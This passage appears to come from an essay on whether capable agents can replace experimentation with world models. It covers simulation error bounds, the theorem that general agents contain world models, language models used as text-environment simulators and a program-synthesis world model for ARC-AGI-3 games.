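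A separate objection is that detailed simulation takes too many resources. Nobody can simulate a large system from the laws of physics up, so people use coarser models and need experiments to find out where those models are accurate. Newtonian mechanics works well for planets, as one commenter noted, but rocket engines and stock markets have no equally simple model. This objection doesn't refute a claim about what is possible in principle, but it gives even a very capable agent a reason to experiment, because a test often takes fewer resources than a sufficiently detailed simulation.

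### How accurate the model has to be

By the simulation lemma, the gain that a model predicts for a policy can be wrong by up to half the L1 error of the transition probabilities times the span. Take a long plan with a span of 100 and a model with an L1 error of 0.01, which means that it assigns half a per cent of the probability to the wrong next states. The gain may then be wrong by

½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5,

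or half the range of possible rewards.

The machine comes fairly close to this limit. If the untested lever breaks it on one pull in 200, a restart takes 100 steps on average, and the model treats the lever as harmless, then the true gain is 0.67 instead of the predicted 1. Unlike in pinball, watching the machine doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that the policy responds to the actual state at every step.

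The model's breakage probability would have to be accurate to within one in 10,000 to guarantee the gain to within 0.01. Showing by experiment, with 95 per cent confidence, that the lever's breakage probability is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pulls without a breakage.

### Why a competent agent must contain a model

Some agents handle many tasks without an explicit model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove under three assumptions that such agents must still learn a world model.

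- **Environment.** There are finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other.
- **Goals.** A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach immediately, at the next step or eventually. Its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.
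- **Competence.** For every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Its choices are deterministic.

Richens and colleagues call the third assumption a regret bound, but it concerns the chance of success, not lost reward. A sub-goal that the agent must reach "eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that takes a million steps when a hundred would be enough can still satisfy the assumption.

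The theorem states that the agent's policy determines every transition probability P up to an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof shows how to extract the probabilities from the agent's policy. Suppose the untested lever breaks the machine on 30 per cent of pulls. We offer the agent a choice of two bets on its next ten pulls. It wins the first bet if at most r of the pulls break the machine, and the second if more than r do. The agent commits to one with its first action, say by pressing a green button for the first bet or a red one for the second. It then pulls the lever ten times, waiting for a restart after each breakage.

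The first bet wins with probability 0.38 for r = 2 and 0.65 for r = 3. A perfect agent therefore presses red for r = 0, 1 and 2 and green from r = 3 on. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.3. We only need to know which button the agent would press, so nobody has to pull the lever.

A less competent agent yields a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It can switch at r = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Each pull adds two sub-goals, the pull itself and its outcome, and the button adds one, so these goals have a depth of 21. At that depth, the formula allows an error of up to 0.20.

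The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth, so making goals a hundred times deeper cuts it to about a tenth. The agent's competence affects the error less unless δ is close to 1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 still reveals the 30 per cent probability to within 0.02. For a nearly perfect agent and deep goals, the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n.

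By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal. To choose the best single action, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from random trajectories of different lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4 per cent. This suggests that good average performance is enough for the extraction to work,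 at least in a small environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. It also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. For example, we can ask the agent to choose between betting that one pull will break the machine and betting that s pulls in a row won't. If the breakage probability is 0.3, the first bet succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the second succeeds 34 per cent of the time for s = 3 and 24 per cent for s = 4. A perfect agent therefore picks the second bet for s = 3 and the first for s = 4, which places the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With bets of this kind on longer runs of both outcomes, the error falls as log n/n.

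His result for environments that the agent can't fully observe is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without noticing, and it can pursue a goal well enough by moving at random. Only the first choice between the two bets requires knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and might also fail if slow success counted for less.

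### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show that the agent plans with that model. Nor does it show that an agent with a model will have low regret, since an agent may know its environment well but plan badly.

The accuracy that the theorem guarantees may also be too low for planning. For the lever that breaks the machine on one pull in 200, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101 has a permitted error of about 0.01. This is twice the probability of breakage, so the extracted model may set that probability to zero. As calculated above, a planner using such a model would lose a third of its expected income. To guarantee the probability to within one in 10,000, the formula requires goals of depth about 1.1 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an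 agent may meet their condition without having learned about rare transitions, which in some environments are the ones that cause the damage.

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state repeatedly. For example, if a machine never restarts after it breaks, no agent can break it three times in ten pulls. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have evolved world models because the risk of death forced them to solve tasks without repeated attempts. That may be true, but an environment where the agent can die doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

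The theorem also does not explain how an agent becomes competent. It supports Ruthenis insofar as it ties general competence to knowledge of how the environment works. Whether an agent can get this knowledge without acting is a separate question, and Richens and colleagues are more cautious about it than Ruthenis is. They conclude that where an accurate model is out of reach, some learning during use will be necessary, and that the speed of interaction with the environment limits this learning.

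### Language models as simulators

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how the world works, so they offer a test of how much general knowledge helps in predicting an environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used them to simulate five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). An agent types a command, and the language model predicts the environment's response.

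Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next response exactly in 65 per cent of cases in ALFWorld, 57 per cent in SciWorld and 18 per cent in TextWorld. With three examples, it reached 77, 73 and 49 per cent. Some errors may only be differences in wording, since a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. Li and colleagues then trained two much smaller models on 40,000 recorded runs from each of these three environments and 70,000 from WebShop. The one based on Qwen2.5-7B reached 99.9 per cent in ALFWorld and 98.6 per cent in SciWorld.

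Li and colleagues tested whole plans by having seven agents carry out tasks inside this trained model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. The agents could not adjust the plan if the real environment responded differently. The table gives averages over the seven agents and omits StableToolBench, where each task has only one step and the model predicted 49 per cent of responses exactly.

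| Environment | Responses predicted exactly | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when replaying actions from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

In the first three environments, plans made in the model worked almost as well as acting directly. In WebShop, they succeeded a third less often, which Li and colleagues attribute to how varied the search results are. Even that is better than the accuracy for single responses might suggest, since if errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be right only about 10 per cent of the time. Many errors evidently concern details that don't affect the plan.

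Planning involved no real interaction, but the training data contained tens of thousands of runs in the same environments. Li and colleagues kept the failed runs so that the model would also learn what happens when an agent makes a mistake. They recommend using such a model to check risky actions before an agent takes them, to prevent irreversible failures. This check can catch mistakes that someone else has already made. In software, researchers can start another run after a failure, but nobody could collect data on fatal mistakes so easily in a hospital or a chemical plant.

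In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers. A planner in an unfamiliar house would not have this information.

All the training data for the four environments in the table came from GPT-4o, so the other six agents test the model on unfamiliar behaviour. In TextWorld, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time, both directly and by replay. But GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 97 per cent directly to 69 per cent by replay, and in WebShop it fell from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that a reliable model needs data from a wide range of behaviour, much as offline learners need data that cover the policy they choose.

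### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games without instructions. The player sees only pixels and has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. Later levels may introduce new objects and rules. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needs.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, tested a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes a world model for each game as a Python program. It repeats these steps:

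1. It records each action and its result, and checks whether the program reproduces everything recorded so far. If not, it rewrites the program.
2. If the program fits, the system either searches it for a sequence of actions that leads to a reward or explores effects it doesn't yet understand.
3. It carries out the plan until the goal is reached or a prediction fails. A failed prediction stops the plan and becomes evidence for the next version of the program.

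The system decides what to explore by counting how often each action has had each effect on each type of object. Suppose the action "move right" sometimes moves the player and sometimes does nothing. Since the games are deterministic, mixed results mean that the model is missing a distinction, in this case whether a wall is in the way. Once the system separates the two situations, the uncertainty about each falls to 1/(n + 1) after n identical results, or to 0.1 after nine. The counts apply to types of object, so a test on one object also provides information about others of the same type, which is the advantage of a structured hypothesis class.

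On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5 per cent, while OPINE-World scored 78.4 per cent and completed 20 games. Without the counts that guide exploration, OPINE-World scored 58.2 per cent and completed 12 games. In several games, this weaker version kept repeating familiar actions and never discovered a rule it needed. Courtis and colleagues also tried random exploration, which often hurt more than it helped.

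According to Courtis and colleagues, the only system that did better on the community leaderboard on July 25, 2026, was NVIDIA's NOOA, which had a reported score of 85.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, that language model scores 4.6 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8.

OPINE-World needs much less experience than the learners in the earlier sections, but it still learned the rules from its own attempts and could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The language model's general knowledge did not replace this experience, since the same model scored almost nothing without OPINE-World's added components, even though it could also act in the games.

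The program's predictions are also least reliable where the system has no experience. In one game, Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same 757 recorded actions and tested their programs on 100,000 transitions from random play. The full version predicted the most transitions correctly. But when a level introduced new rules, the program usually needed substantial changes. Courtis and colleagues state that a program that fits all past observations is not guaranteed to be correct about objects the system has never touched, and that handling random or continuous environments would require major extensions.

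The system acts on its best current program and corrects that program after a failure. This approach, like the optimism of R-max and UCRL2, works only where mistakes can be undone. In a game that restarts, a failed plan wastes only a few actions.
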